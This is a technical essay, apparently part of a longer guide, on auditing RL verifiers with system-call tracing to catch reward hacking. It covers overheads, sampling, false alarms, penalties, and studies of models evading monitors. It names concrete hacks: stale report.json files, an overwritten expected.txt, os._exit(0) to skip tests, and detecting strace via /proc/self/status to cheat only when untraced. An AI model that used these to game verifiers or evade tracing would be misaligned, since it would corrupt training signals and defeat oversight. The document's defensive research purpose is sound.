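The solution has to run in a process that is isolated from the verifier. A child process starts with a copy of its parent's memory, so a worker that creates a child for each attempt must not load the expected answers beforehand, unless the child replaces that memory by calling `execve`, as in line 2. The solution needs a separate account with no permission to debug the verifier or write to its files, and it should inherit only the descriptors for its own pipes. It should return its answer as plain text or numbers, because loading some Python formats for saved objects can run code in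 the verifier. With these precautions, an attempt to alter the verifier has to go through a system call, which the kernel can refuse and the tracer can record.

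## The cost of tracing at the scale of training

When the solution runs in a separate process, more of the check happens through system calls, and each call takes longer when a tracer records it. The delay may be a fraction of a second per verifier run, but a training run repeats it thousands of times per step and also has to store the traces. The delay can also change rewards if it pushes a correct solution past its time limit.

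### Calls times cost per call

The time that tracing adds to one verifier run is roughly

ΔT = n·c + ℓ + a

Here n is the number of calls the tracer handles, c is the time it spends on each, ℓ is the time to write the log and a is the time to analyse it. Only n·c necessarily slows the verifier. Logging and analysis can run on other processor cores or after the trainer receives the reward, unless the trainer waits for the audit's result before updating the model.

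If tracing adds time c to each of a verifier's n calls, it slows the verifier by a fraction r·c, where r = n/T is the number of calls per second and T is the normal running time. A program that makes few calls per second therefore barely slows down, however long it runs. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) reports higher overhead for programs that made more calls per unit of time. Recording system activity added negligible time to a build of the Linux kernel and up to 15% to Postmark, a benchmark that imitates a mail server by creating, reading and deleting many small files.

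*Software Performance Analysis* (Dagenais, Yaghmour and colleagues, 2005) puts c at several microseconds for strace. Compressing a 64 MB file with gzip, which is mostly computation, took 28.16 seconds without strace and 30.97 seconds with it, an increase of 10%.

The figure of 5 microseconds per call is old, and newer results suggest a higher one. Grayson, Aguilar and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark suite and performance analysis of user-space provenance collectors*, found that Postmark took 7.5 times as long under strace. At 5 microseconds per call, that slowdown would require 1.3 million calls per second on a single core, which is hardly plausible for a program that creates and deletes files. A cautious estimate for strace today might be 25 microseconds per call.

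The time that tracing adds also depends on what the tracer does each time it stops the process. Dagenais and colleagues had a debugger stop gzip 6.9 million times and print one character at each stop. The run took over two hours instead of half a minute, so each stop added about a millisecond.

Consider two verifiers, with illustrative call counts. One runs a test suite that opens many small files and starts many short processes. It normally takes 10 seconds and makes 400,000 calls. The other runs a numerical simulation for 60 seconds and makes 20,000 calls. The table gives the time strace would add to each:

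| Calls that stop the process | Test suite, 5 µs per call | Test suite, 25 µs per call | Simulation, 25 µs per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 s (20%) | 10 s (100%) | 0.5 s (0.8%) |
| The set recommended earlier (half of all calls) | 1 s (10%) | 5 s (50%) | 0.25 s (0.4%) |
| Only file opens and process starts and exits (a tenth) | 0.2 s (2%) | 1 s (10%) | 0.05 s (0.1%) |

The reductions in the lower rows require strace's `--seccomp-bpf` option, because without it a filter shrinks the log but leaves n unchanged. The filter with the least overhead also omits the evidence that pytest read `out.txt`.

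The model gives only a first estimate. Grayson and colleagues found that slowdowns aren't a simple linear function of call counts, and that a program whose call counts are the average of two other programs' counts may not have the average of their running times. A team should time its own verifiers with and without the tracer before relying on the estimate.

### Measurements from other kinds of software

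The published figures below come from scientific programs, web servers, file benchmarks and coding agents, so they are indirect evidence about verifiers. The workload affects tracing overhead more than the choice of tool does.

Grayson and colleagues ran each program three times on a single core, with strace recording file, network and process calls but not reads and writes. The last column below is a judgement about which verifier each workload resembles.

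| Workload | Added time under strace | Similar verifier |
|---|---|---|
| BLAST, which searches genetic sequences | 2% | One long computation |
| SPLASH-3, a set of computing benchmarks | 16% | Numerical tests that load data |
| Data-science programs in Python | 84% | Pytest importing many libraries |
| Compiling with gcc | 206% | A verifier that builds the submitted source |
| Small command-line tools, run repeatedly | 280% | A test suite that starts a process for each test |
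| Postmark | 650% | Tests that create and delete many small files |

The geometric mean overhead across all the workloads tested was 66%. This average is of little use for planning a training run, because the overhead for a mathematics verifier and a compiler task could differ by a factor of a hundred.

Tools that record inside the kernel can slow programs far less, but their figures need checking for lost events. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) tested several of these tools on Postmark and on a script that repeatedly starts a small program. auditd lost no events because it held the benchmarks back until it could keep up, which made Postmark run about eight times slower and the script about five times slower. Sysdig, a monitoring tool, could record everything only after the researchers slowed the benchmarks by a factor of about three.

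CamFlow is a research system that records system activity through the kernel's security hooks. Its paper, *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017), reported an overhead of at most 11% on Postmark. Sekar and colleagues measured roughly the same overhead when they ran Postmark at full speed, but CamFlow dropped about two thirds of the events they counted. With that many events missing, most verifier audits would end in "unknown", so an overhead figure is of little use without a loss figure.

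eAudit, their own eBPF tool, recorded 80 kinds of call without loss at an overhead of 4.5%. This counts the processor time of the collecting program, and by that definition it would leave out time that the eBPF programs add to the traced process. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, compared total processor time with and without tracing. They found that eAudit added 5.9% to a web server and 12% to a file benchmark, again without loss. For SPADE, a system built on auditd, they measured 13.4% on a process-starting workload and losses of 91 to 99%. This looks inconsistent with the earlier auditd result, but an overloaded audit system can either delay the program or discard records, depending on its settings.

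eAudit is cheap partly because it doesn't send each event separately. It collects p events in a small buffer on each processor core before placing them in the shared ring buffer as one message, and it wakes the logging program once every w messages. The cost per event is then

c = t_b + t_q/p + t_s/(w·p)

where t_b is the time to record and store an event, t_q the time to queue a message and t_s the time to wake the logging program. Sekar and colleagues lost up to 60% of events on 12 busy cores with p = 1, and none with p = 18 or more. The default is 100.

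Larger values of p and w also leave more events waiting in memory, up to (N + w)·p on N cores. If overhead and waiting matter equally, the best w minimises the product (t_q + t_s/w)(N + w), which gives w = √(N·t_s/t_q). With 12 cores, w = 8 and p = 100, up to 2,000 events can be waiting when a verifier exits. The tracer has to flush them before it writes its end marker, or the trace may be missing the verifier's last reads.

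Tracing overhead is higher on a busy machine. *Are we there yet?* (2023) tested auditd, sysdig and another collector on web servers and found up to 821% overhead on single-core machines, where the tracer and server compete for the same processor. The researchers called this a lower bound because the collectors wrote only to memory. A host full of running verifiers also has few idle cores to run the tracer.

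### Filtering on a shared host

When a team traces only some of the sandboxes on a host, it matters where the tracer discards events from the others. Houssel and colleagues ran the same workload in two containers and traced one of them, using eBPF programs on security-module hooks. For a workload that starts processes, they measured these overheads:

- 0.45% when they attached the program to the traced container's control group, so that it never ran for the other container.
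- 0.85% when the program ran for both containers and checked which one the event came from.
- 1.66% when the program recorded everything and a later stage discarded half.

On a file-writing workload the differences were smaller, from 7.89% to 9.55%. Each test recorded one kind of event, so these figures compare filters but don't predict the overhead of a full tracer. Half the events in the tests were relevant, but if a team traces 5% of its sandboxes, a program that checks every event runs about 20 times for each event it keeps. Attaching the program to the control group should therefore save more than it did in the tests.

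This kind of attachment requires Linux 6.0 or later and security-module hooks for eBPF. Sekar and colleagues note that some distributions, such as Ubuntu, leave these hooks switched off.

Recording return values also adds overhead, which a verifier audit has to accept. Most eBPF programs need a second hook to capture these values, and Houssel and colleagues found that this roughly doubles the work per event. In one configuration, the overhead on the process workload rose from 1.04% to 2.04%.

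### Why figures from agents are too low

Measurements on coding agents seem closer to the subject, and they show little overhead. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) timed Claude Code on three tasks with and without their eBPF tool. Exploring a repository took 132.33 seconds with the tool and 127.98 without it (3.4% more), writing code took 23.64 and 22.54 (4.9% more), and compiling a repository took 92.72 and 92.40 (0.4% more). Each figure comes from three runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

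An agent spends much of its time waiting for a language model on another machine, and it makes few system calls while it waits. If it waits for a share u of the time and tracing slows its local work by σ, the overall slowdown is (1 − u)·σ. With u = 90% and σ = 50%, that is 5%. A test suite hardly waits, so the same tracer would slow it by nearly 50%.

Waiting explains only part of these results, because the compilation task had the lowest overhead and presumably the most local work. AgentSight records a limited set of calls, which keeps n small, and its builds ran in parallel on a machine that may have had idle cores. The difference of 0.3 seconds over three runs could also be noise. In the later AgentLoupe tests, the same tool added 1.7% overhead to compiling. Neither result is much help in estimating the overhead when a tracer has to record every read and write a verifier makes.

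### How many episodes, and how much log

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) show the scale of a recent training run in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents that share a workspace. They collected a group of 16 attempts at each task, with 200 groups per step at first and up to 900 later, which makes 3,200 to 14,400 episodes per step. Their count of 101,000 episodes over the last seven steps agrees with the upper figure. The run lasted 200 steps and covered 147 environments, and the time limit for an episode rose from two hours to just over five.

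A verifier can run more than once per episode. In Avalon-M1, rewards belong to individual tool calls, and an environment can give them as the work progresses, for example based on the proportion of tests that the current program passes.

Each session that executes code gets its own gVisor sandbox, so an eBPF tracer on the host would miss the verifier's calls. Zarov and colleagues also report that processes in the sandbox can't trace one another, which would presumably rule out strace. Tracing this run would therefore depend on gVisor's own event stream, which none of the overheads above apply to.

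A training step might have 8,192 episodes, such as 512 tasks with 16 attempts each, and one verifier run per episode. If the episodes finish evenly over an hour and each verifier takes 60 seconds, about 137 verifiers are running at any moment. If tracing adds 5 seconds of processor time to each run, it uses 11.4 core-hours per step and about 2,300 over 200 steps. At a few cents per core-hour, that comes to around a hundred dollars, so the cost of processor time is unlikely to determine whether tracing is worthwhile.

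Storage can be a larger burden. If each run produces 10,000 events of 200 bytes, the step produces 82 million events and 16.4 GB of log. The record format changes this a great deal. The table uses the average record sizes that Sekar and colleagues measured on Postmark:

| Record format | Bytes per event | One step | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| eAudit's compact format | 17 | 1.4 GB | 0.3 TB |
| Sysdig | 175 | 14 GB | 2.9 TB |
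| The example above | 200 | 16 GB | 3.3 TB |
| auditd | 850 | 70 GB | 14 TB |

These sizes leave out the data that a process reads or writes, which strace includes up to its length limit. The number of events is just as uncertain. One run of the test suite from the cost model would produce 200,000 events with the recommended filter. At 200 bytes per event, all the runs in a step would produce 328 GB.

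Recording the agent's own turn to find out who last changed a grader file could take much more space, since a turn can last hours. Sekar and colleagues estimate that one ordinary host would produce over 400 GB per day, even with sysdig and an event rate one tenth of Postmark's. Most teams would have to analyse traces as they arrive, keep the ones that fail the audit and a small sample of the rest, and reduce the others to a result and a final digest. At one kilobyte per episode, these summaries take up 8 MB per step.

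### Late batches and changed rewards

In a simple training loop, the model's update waits for every episode in the batch, so the slowest verifier sets the pace. Rare delays then become common ones. If tracing causes one verifier run in 10,000 to stall for a minute, the chance that at least one of 8,192 runs stalls is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^8,192 ≈ 56%

and more than half of all steps lose a minute. An average overhead of 1% could hide this completely, so a trial should measure the slowest runs as well as the mean.

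Avalon-M1's training system is less exposed to delays from slow verifiers because it starts new groups continuously, lets tool calls continue while the model trains, and updates on whichever groups have finished. A slow verifier still holds up the other 15 attempts in its group, and the model that produced them may be several updates old by the time the group is ready.

When a verifier has a time limit, tracing can slow a correct solution enough to change its reward. The teaching example described earlier gives a reward of 0 if pytest runs for more than three seconds. A correct solution that normally takes 2.5 seconds would take 3.75 with a tracing overhead of 50%, so its reward would change from 1 to 0. With a time limit L and a fractional overhead σ, tracing causes every correct solution that normally takes between L/(1 + σ) and L to time out. For the three-second limit, that range is 2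 to 3 seconds at 50% overhead and 2.94 to 3 seconds at 2%.

Such an error can dominate a group's learning signal just as a false 1 can. If all eight attempts at a task are correct and one times out, the advantages are those of the earlier example with their signs reversed. The errors aren't random, because tracing slows solutions in proportion to the number of system calls they make. Training could therefore gradually discourage programs that use many files or processes, even though avoiding them is not part of the task. Zarov and colleagues warn that false zeros in general correlate with behaviour and so bias learning instead of only adding noise.

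Some remedies are cheap:

- The team can run known correct solutions with and without the tracer and raise the limit for traced runs by the slowdown it measures.
- If a traced run times out, the trainer can repeat it without the tracer and use the second reward.
- A limit on the solution's processor time is less sensitive to a crowded machine than a limit on elapsed time, although some of the tracer's work still counts towards it.

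Teams can also grade every episode without a tracer and regrade a sample under strace afterwards. The tracer then can't affect the reward, but the second run may not reproduce the fault. In a clean sandbox, for example, the old `report.json` that produced the false reward of 1 would be gone.

For tasks that reward speed, the verifier should check correctness under the tracer and measure speed without it, because a tracer would make a program with many system calls look slower than an equally fast one with few.

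### Sampling

Tracing a sample of episodes reduces every cost in proportion. Suppose a share p of episodes skip verification and the team traces a random share s. If the audit recognises every skip it traces, the chance of catching at least one in N episodes is

P = 1 − (1 − p·s)^N

If verification is skipped in 0.1% of episodes (p) and the team traces 5% of episodes (s), a step of 8,192 episodes (N) has about eight skipped verifications and about 410 traced episodes. The chance of catching at least one skip is 34% per step and 98% over ten steps. If the team recognises only a share d of the skips it traces, p·s becomes p·s·d, and with d = 50% the chance over ten steps falls to 87%.

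If a team traces m random episodes and finds no skipped verification, it can still be 95% confident that p is below about 3/m. Ten steps with no skips found give roughly 4,100 traces and a bound of 0.07%. That bound may not be low enough for a fault the model can learn to exploit, because p can rise quickly once training rewards the fault.

The way a team samples attempts affects its chance of detecting skipped verifications. Skips often come in clusters, since a broken test affects all attempts at its task. Suppose that whenever verification is skipped, it is skipped for all 16 attempts at a task. At p = 0.1%, such a group appears in about every second step. A team that traces every attempt in 5% of the groups has only a 2.6% chance per step of finding one, and 23% over ten steps. Tracing the same number of attempts, but choosing them individually, raises the chance to almost 30% per step.

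Many faults affect a whole environment from the start, and random sampling finds these slowly. Tracing the first five episodes of each of Avalon-M1's 147 environments would take 735 traces, about 5% of the episodes in one late training step. The team could repeat this whenever someone changes a verifier.

The team can improve the odds further by tracing only rewarded episodes, since a skipped verification does the most damage when it returns a 1. If 20% of episodes get a reward and all the skips are among them, the same 410 traces cover a quarter of the rewarded episodes, and the chance of catching a skip rises from 34% to 87% per step. The advantage shrinks as the model improves, and the chance falls to 40% once 80% of episodes get a reward.

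Avalon-M1 offers some evidence that cheating is concentrated among high scores. In one audit of SWE-rebench V2, one of its sets of software tasks, 11 of the 19 full rewards involved fetching material over the network. Those verifiers may well have run their tests properly, so this is only an analogy for skipped verification. The auditors also examined the three best sessions in each environment and looked for many sessions with exactly the same score. A team could use both methods to choose which episodes to trace.

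The reward isn't known until the verifier has finished, which is too late to start a tracer. A team can instead trace every episode with a light eBPF tool and keep only the traces of rewarded episodes. In the example where 20% of episodes are rewarded, this cuts the log from 16.4 to 3.3 GB per step and avoids most of the analysis, but every verifier still runs with the tracer attached.

Unusually fast runs are also worth tracing. A solution that ends pytest with `os._exit(0)` exits before the tests finish, so the team can compare each running time with that of a known correct solution to the same task. This comparison misses any fault that leaves the running time unchanged, such as an overwritten `expected.txt`, and a model could learn to evade it by adding a pause.

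Random traces are still needed because targeted ones can't be used to estimate how common skipped verification is across all episodes. Targeted traces also miss cases where the verifier crashes before running a correct solution and returns 0. A reasonable split of the 410 traces might be 100 from random episodes and 310 from rewarded or fast ones.

Random sampling works as calculated only if the candidate solution behaves the same way whether or not the team is tracing it. A program can detect strace by reading `/proc/self/status`, where Linux normally lists the tracer's process ID. A model that had learned to check this file could cheat in the untraced 95% of episodes and avoid cheating in the rest. An eBPF program on the host doesn't appear in this file, which is a reason to prefer it for sampling even where strace would be fast enough.

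## False alarms, and what to do with a flagged reward

If a team runs `grade.py` twice on the same correct `solution.py`, the two traces differ on nearly every line, if only because the process IDs change. An audit that flagged every difference would flag every episode. The team needs to know how honest runs vary, how often its rule is wrong, and how a wrong flag affects the model once the trainer acts on it.

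### Why honest runs differ

Most of the variation has ordinary causes:

- When Python imports a module, or the system looks for a shared library, it tries a list of directories in order. Each directory without the file can add a failed lookup, and the list depends on environment variables and installed packages.
- Later runs may read the bytecode cache that the first run in a sandbox wrote, and so open different files.
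- Pytest and other tools create temporary files with random or numbered names.
- If pytest spreads the tests over several worker processes, the order of events changes from run to run, and so does the worker that runs each test.
- A verifier that retries a failed download or an unreliable test leaves two sets of events for one step.
- A package update changes paths and digests in every episode at once.

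### Building a baseline

A baseline describes what honest runs have in common. To build one, the team runs the verifier many times on a known good solution and a known bad one, with the same image, number of workers and machine load as in training. The bad solution matters because pytest behaves differently when a test fails. For example, it may open source files to print the failing lines, and it exits with a different code. If the baseline included only passing runs, this normal behavior would look unusual.

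The team then normalises the traces by replacing details that change for no important reason. Here is an invented excerpt from two honest runs:

```
Run A, before
4102 openat(..., "/ep/0017/tests/test_sort.py", O_RDONLY) = 3
4102 openat(..., "/tmp/tmpk3x9/log", O_RDWR|O_CREAT|O_EXCL, 0600) = 4
4103 openat(..., "/ep/0017/out.txt", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666) = 4
4102 openat(..., "/ep/0017/out.txt", O_RDONLY) = 5

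Run B, before
5230 openat(..., "/ep/0242/tests/test_sort.py", O_RDONLY) = 3
5230 openat(..., "/tmp/tmpq81d/log", O_RDWR|O_CREAT|O_EXCL, 0600) = 6
5231 openat(..., "/ep/0242/out.txt", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC, 0666) = 4
5230 openat(..., "/ep/0242/out.txt", O_RDONLY) = 7

Both runs, after
pytest     open to read    WORK/tests/test_sort.py   ok   digest 9c07
pytest     create          TMP1/log                  ok
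solution   open to write   WORK/out.txt              ok
pytest     open to read    WORK/out.txt              ok   last writer: solution
```

Each process number becomes the process's role in the process tree, and the episode's directory becomes `WORK`. The randomly named directory becomes `TMP1`, numbered by order of first appearance, so later accesses to the same directory get the same label.

Normalising too much destroys evidence. If every path ending in `python3` became "python3", the trace would hide a fake interpreter in an earlier search directory. Placeholders should therefore replace only names that an approved process generated, and the trace should keep the digests and last writers. With parallel workers, the audit should compare only the orderings its rule depends on, such as the solution writing `out.txt` before pytest reads it.

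A few baseline runs are not enough to reveal the less common events in honest runs. An event that occurs in 5% of honest runs has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of not appearing in 20 baseline runs, and a 5% chance of not appearing in 60.

Most deviations from the baseline should not count against an episode. A deviation should count if the trace lacks an event that every honest run contains, such as pytest reading `expected.txt`, or includes one that no honest run should contain, such as the solution writing to that file. An extra failed lookup or a second download attempt should just be logged for occasional review, unless the lookup was for a file that every baseline run found, as in the FrontierSWE attack.

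### Confirmed, contradicted and unknown

The audit gives each traced reward one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Evidence | Example from the sorting task |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The trace is complete and supports all three facts behind the reward | Pytest ran `solution.py`, read its `out.txt`, loaded only approved grader files and wrote the report |
| Contradicted | A recorded event rules out one of the facts, or a required event is missing from a part of the trace known to be complete | The solution overwrote `expected.txt` before pytest read it, or no process loaded `solution.py` |
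| Unknown | The trace neither supports all three facts nor rules one out | The tracer lost events while pytest was reading files, or pytest loaded a library with no approved digest |

One contradicted fact is enough to contradict the reward, but all three must be confirmed to confirm it. An incomplete trace can be enough for a contradiction. If the tracer recorded the solution overwriting `expected.txt` and pytest then reading it, the reward is contradicted even if the trace has a gap elsewhere, unless another process could have restored the file during that gap, before pytest read it.

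A package update should produce a result of "unknown" until someone approves the new file digests. Treating every unfamiliar file as a contradiction would flag thousands of honest episodes on the day of the update. *RewardHackingAgents* similarly kept an inconclusive label for scores that disagreed without other evidence.

However, a reward marked "unknown" must not be treated as "confirmed" by default. Otherwise, programs that overload the tracer would keep rewards that programs with more complete traces lose, and training could make such programs more common.

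### Why most flags can be wrong

Take 10,000 rewarded episodes in which 1% of the rewards came from skipped verification. Suppose the rule catches 95% of these and falsely flags 2% of honest episodes. It then flags 95 of the 100 skips and 198 of the 9,900 honest episodes. Only 95 of the 293 flags, or 32%, are real. In general, the share of flags that are real is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of rewarded episodes that skipped verification, d the share of skips the rule catches and f the share of honest episodes it flags. If p is 0.1%, only 4.5% of flags are real.

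Cutting false alarms helps much more than catching the last few skips. With p at 1%, catching every skip raises the share of flags that are real from 32% to 34%, but reducing f from 2% to 0.2% raises it to 83%. This is why the baseline deserves so much work. These rates are illustrative, as no published study appears to have measured them for traces of verifiers.

A second signal also helps if its errors are independent of the trace rule's. Suppose it catches 80% of skips and falsely flags 5% of honest episodes, which is worse than the trace rule on both counts. If the team acts only when both signals agree, 76 skips and about 10 honest episodes stay flagged, so 88% of flags are real. The team then misses 19 skips that the trace rule had caught.

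The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the two signals raise false alarms independently. An unusual but honest solution may trigger both. If half of the trace rule's false alarms also trigger the second signal, 99 false alarms remain and the share of flags that are real falls to 43%. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine language-model judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

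A useful second signal should therefore draw on different evidence. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a coding model was trained, mentions a search for identical or very similar patches that received different grades. In the sorting task, two nearly identical programs with rewards of 1 and 0 would suggest a faulty verifier run, whatever the tracer recorded.

A language model that reads the agent's transcript is another candidate. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on 517 synthetic coding transcripts that human reviewers had checked. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it judged transcripts singly and 63% when it compared several at once. F1 combines missed hacks and false alarms, so it can't be used as d in the formula. Detection improved when a larger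 share of the transcripts in each group were honest, which suits training runs where most episodes are honest.

### Environments with planted shortcuts

To measure d and f, a team needs episodes whose true status it knows. One way to get them is to plant a shortcut and record whether the agent used it.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (May 2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues gave each agent in 21 text games a simulated file system with shortcuts planted in it. Single-player games had a hidden file with the solution and, in some games, a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, the agent could read its opponent's instructions or add text to what the opponent saw. The software around the game handled every action, so it could flag each use of a shortcut without a human or a language model judging the transcript.

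Twelve models each played five sequences of three games in every environment. The share of sequences with at least one hack, averaged over the four shortcuts, ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In further experiments with five models, hacking generally increased with game difficulty, and prompts that forbade hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. A model that had hacked once in a sequence almost always hacked again.

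In August 2026, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder named `admin`, with a note that agents should not explore it. They watched the planted files with inotify, a Linux interface that reports file accesses but not which process made them. The verifier's script collected the flags when the agent had finished. Five models attempted every task under five prompts. The table gives the share of completed runs that touched the planted files under three of the prompts:

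| Model | No warning | General warning against hacking | Told not to read `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Each figure comes from fewer than 90 runs, so differences of a few points could be chance. The flags are reliable evidence of access, but they don't show why the agent opened a file or whether it used the contents. The rates are lower bounds, because the watchers can't detect shortcuts that nobody planted. A model's hacking rate with one kind of shortcut is weak evidence of its rate with others. Of four models also tested on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, GLM-5.2 hacked least often there and most often here.

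Both projects test how the agent behaves. An agent can read the planted solution and then submit a program that the verifier runs and checks in full, in which case a tracer of verifiers should return "confirmed". To test such a tracer, the team has to plant faults in the verification. Before each test episode, it could randomly choose to leave an old `report.json`, add a `conftest.py`, replace `expected.txt` or change nothing. A record of that choice, kept on the host, would show which fault, if any, was planted. The team would also have to check that the fault took effect, since pytest may overwrite the old report before `grade.py` reads it.

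The team measures false alarms on the unchanged episodes, which should include awkward honest cases such as retries, timeouts and solutions that start many processes. With 200 effective faults and a catch rate of 95%, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Measuring false alarms takes more episodes because the false-alarm rate, f, is small. With 5,000 honest episodes and a rate of 2%, the margin is about 0.4 percentage points.

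The measured catch rate depends on the mix of planted faults. A rule that catches every old report but no in-process tampering scores 90% if old reports make up 90% of the planted faults, and 50% if they make up half. Separate rates for each type of fault are more informative than an average.

### Rerun, drop, set to zero or stop

The best first response to a flag is usually to rerun the verifier on the saved submission, in a clean sandbox with approved grader files, and use the new result as the reward. In the example with 293 flags, this adds about 3% to the number of verifier runs on rewarded episodes. An honest solution normally keeps its reward of 1, so a false alarm only adds the time for a rerun. If a correct solution was never checked the first time, the rerun gives it the right reward.

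Reruns have biases of their own. A fault in the approved tests will recur, and an unreliable test gives legitimate flagged solutions a second chance to fail. Some submissions are also hard to move to a clean sandbox. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng et al.), for example, checks software migrations by querying the running application, so the sandbox would have to rebuild and start the application first.

Dropping a flagged episode removes it from the update. False alarms will probably fall more often on solutions with unusual file or process activity, so the model will learn less from those solutions. If false alarms were random, the trainer would only lose a little data. True flags may also cluster on hard tasks, since the results from the text games suggest that models hack more on them. Dropping flagged episodes can therefore shift training towards easy tasks.

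*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes excluding confirmed hacks from training and flagging suspicious cases for review. That policy fits the three verdicts well, since "contradicted" episodes can be dropped and "unknown" ones examined further. Zarov and colleagues note that a trainer can retry or drop a lost session but treats a false zero as a real outcome. They advise teams to keep runtime flags informational and to allow any block to be re-evaluated.

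When the flag is wrong, setting the reward to zero does the most damage. Like the false timeouts that tracing can cause, one false zero among eight correct attempts teaches the model to avoid an honest solution. If the trainer dropped that attempt instead, the other seven rewards would be equal and the task would have no effect on the model. When the flag is right, a zero can discourage skipping verification. In a group with four honest passes, three failures and one skipped verification, the skip's advantage is about +0.77 if its reward stands and −1 if the trainer sets it to zero. Dropping the attempt neither reinforces the skip nor discourages it.

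The Beam report describes the harsher choice of giving zero reward to submissions that a language-model judge classifies as successful hacks. The judge examines submissions that pass the tests, after they have been graded in a separate environment.

Skipping can still be worthwhile even if flagged rewards are set to zero. If the rule catches 95% of skips, a skip earns 0.05 on average. If the rule also falsely flags 2% of honest successes, an honest attempt that succeeds with probability q earns 0.98q on average. Skipping therefore has a higher expected reward whenever q is below about 5%, which is common on very hard tasks.

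Stopping the run makes sense when a fault affects many episodes. A single flag isn't enough reason to stop, because a step with 1,600 rewarded episodes would produce about 32 false alarms if the team traced them all. A better trigger is reruns overturning several contradicted rewards in one environment. The team can first withdraw that environment and stop the whole run only if the fault is in shared software. Stopping unnecessarily wastes time but doesn't change the model, although withdrawing environments changes the mix of tasks. If the run stops too late, false rewards will already have affected the model's parameters, so the team may have to return to an earlier copy.

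Flagged episodes could also be used to build training examples. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes examples in which the model reflects on the faulty reasoning behind a hack, revises that turn and continues properly. It reports that these examples improved the model's alignment. Building them from traces would require reliable flags, since a false alarm would present honest work as a mistake.

### Would a penalty teach the model to satisfy the rule?

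Studies of other monitors suggest that it could. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in a coding environment with the same flaw as the `run_tests()` experiment. They penalised answers flagged by a language-model judge or by a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, because the model found hacks that the monitors missed.

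The pattern of a monitor's errors mattered more than its initial accuracy. Simulated monitors that made random errors and were right 90% or 70% of the time matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because a model can't learn to exploit random errors. *Checking the Checkers* reaches a similar conclusion about verifiers. In one study it covers, reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics benchmark only from 76% to 72%. In another, a verifier wrongly accepted answers that contained a particular word, and accuracy fell from 86% to below 1%.

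Trace errors are closer to the harmful kind because they are consistent. A rule that misses in-process tampering misses it every time, so a model can learn to exploit the gap.

A weaker response to a flagged reward can still let hacking through. Wong and colleagues found that light penalties failed to suppress hacking, while heavy ones suppressed it better but encouraged evasion. With the heaviest penalty, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers. Dropping flagged episodes stopped the model from shifting its activations to evade the probe, but some runs still hacked in ways the probe already missed. Dropping episodes also selects for hacks that the monitor misses, because only those hacks remain in the update.

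Penalizing solutions that a detector flags can reduce cheating. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3-8B with penalties from several detectors. Without a penalty, 82 to 91% of passing solutions cheated. Strong penalties from a detector that read the model's activations reduced this to between 1 and 5%. When the detector relied on the wording of the code, the model learned to avoid its cues, and cheating returned to 46% of passing training attempts by step 240. A detector that used structural features of the code and tests remained effective over the same period. These runs were short and used one small model, so they don't show that structural detectors resist evasion indefinitely.

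The risk that a model learns to fake a verifier trace depends on what it must do to satisfy the rule. If the rule only requires some process to open `solution.py` and `out.txt`, the model could learn to produce those events without a real check. It can't easily do this if the host starts the approved verifier, the grader files are read-only and the solution runs in an isolated process. Training then pushes the model towards exploiting weaknesses in the tests instead.

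Blocking a forbidden action is safer than penalising the model for it, and basing rewards on a rerun is safer than basing them on how typical a trace looks. Deviations from the baseline, such as an unusual running time, work better as private warnings that never affect the reward, because otherwise training would teach the model to imitate the baseline.

The team also needs evidence that the trace rule doesn't supply, which it can get by having people review a random sample of confirmed rewards or by running stronger hidden tests on the sample. Moya and colleagues show that such audits provide information about correctness that the training record lacks. Their method uses labels from a partial audit to adjust the model's updates, and in their experiments it reduced wrongly accepted answers and increased correct ones. If the share of confirmed rewards rises while the sampled solutions get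 worse, the model may have learned to satisfy the trace rule, or the tests may be too weak.
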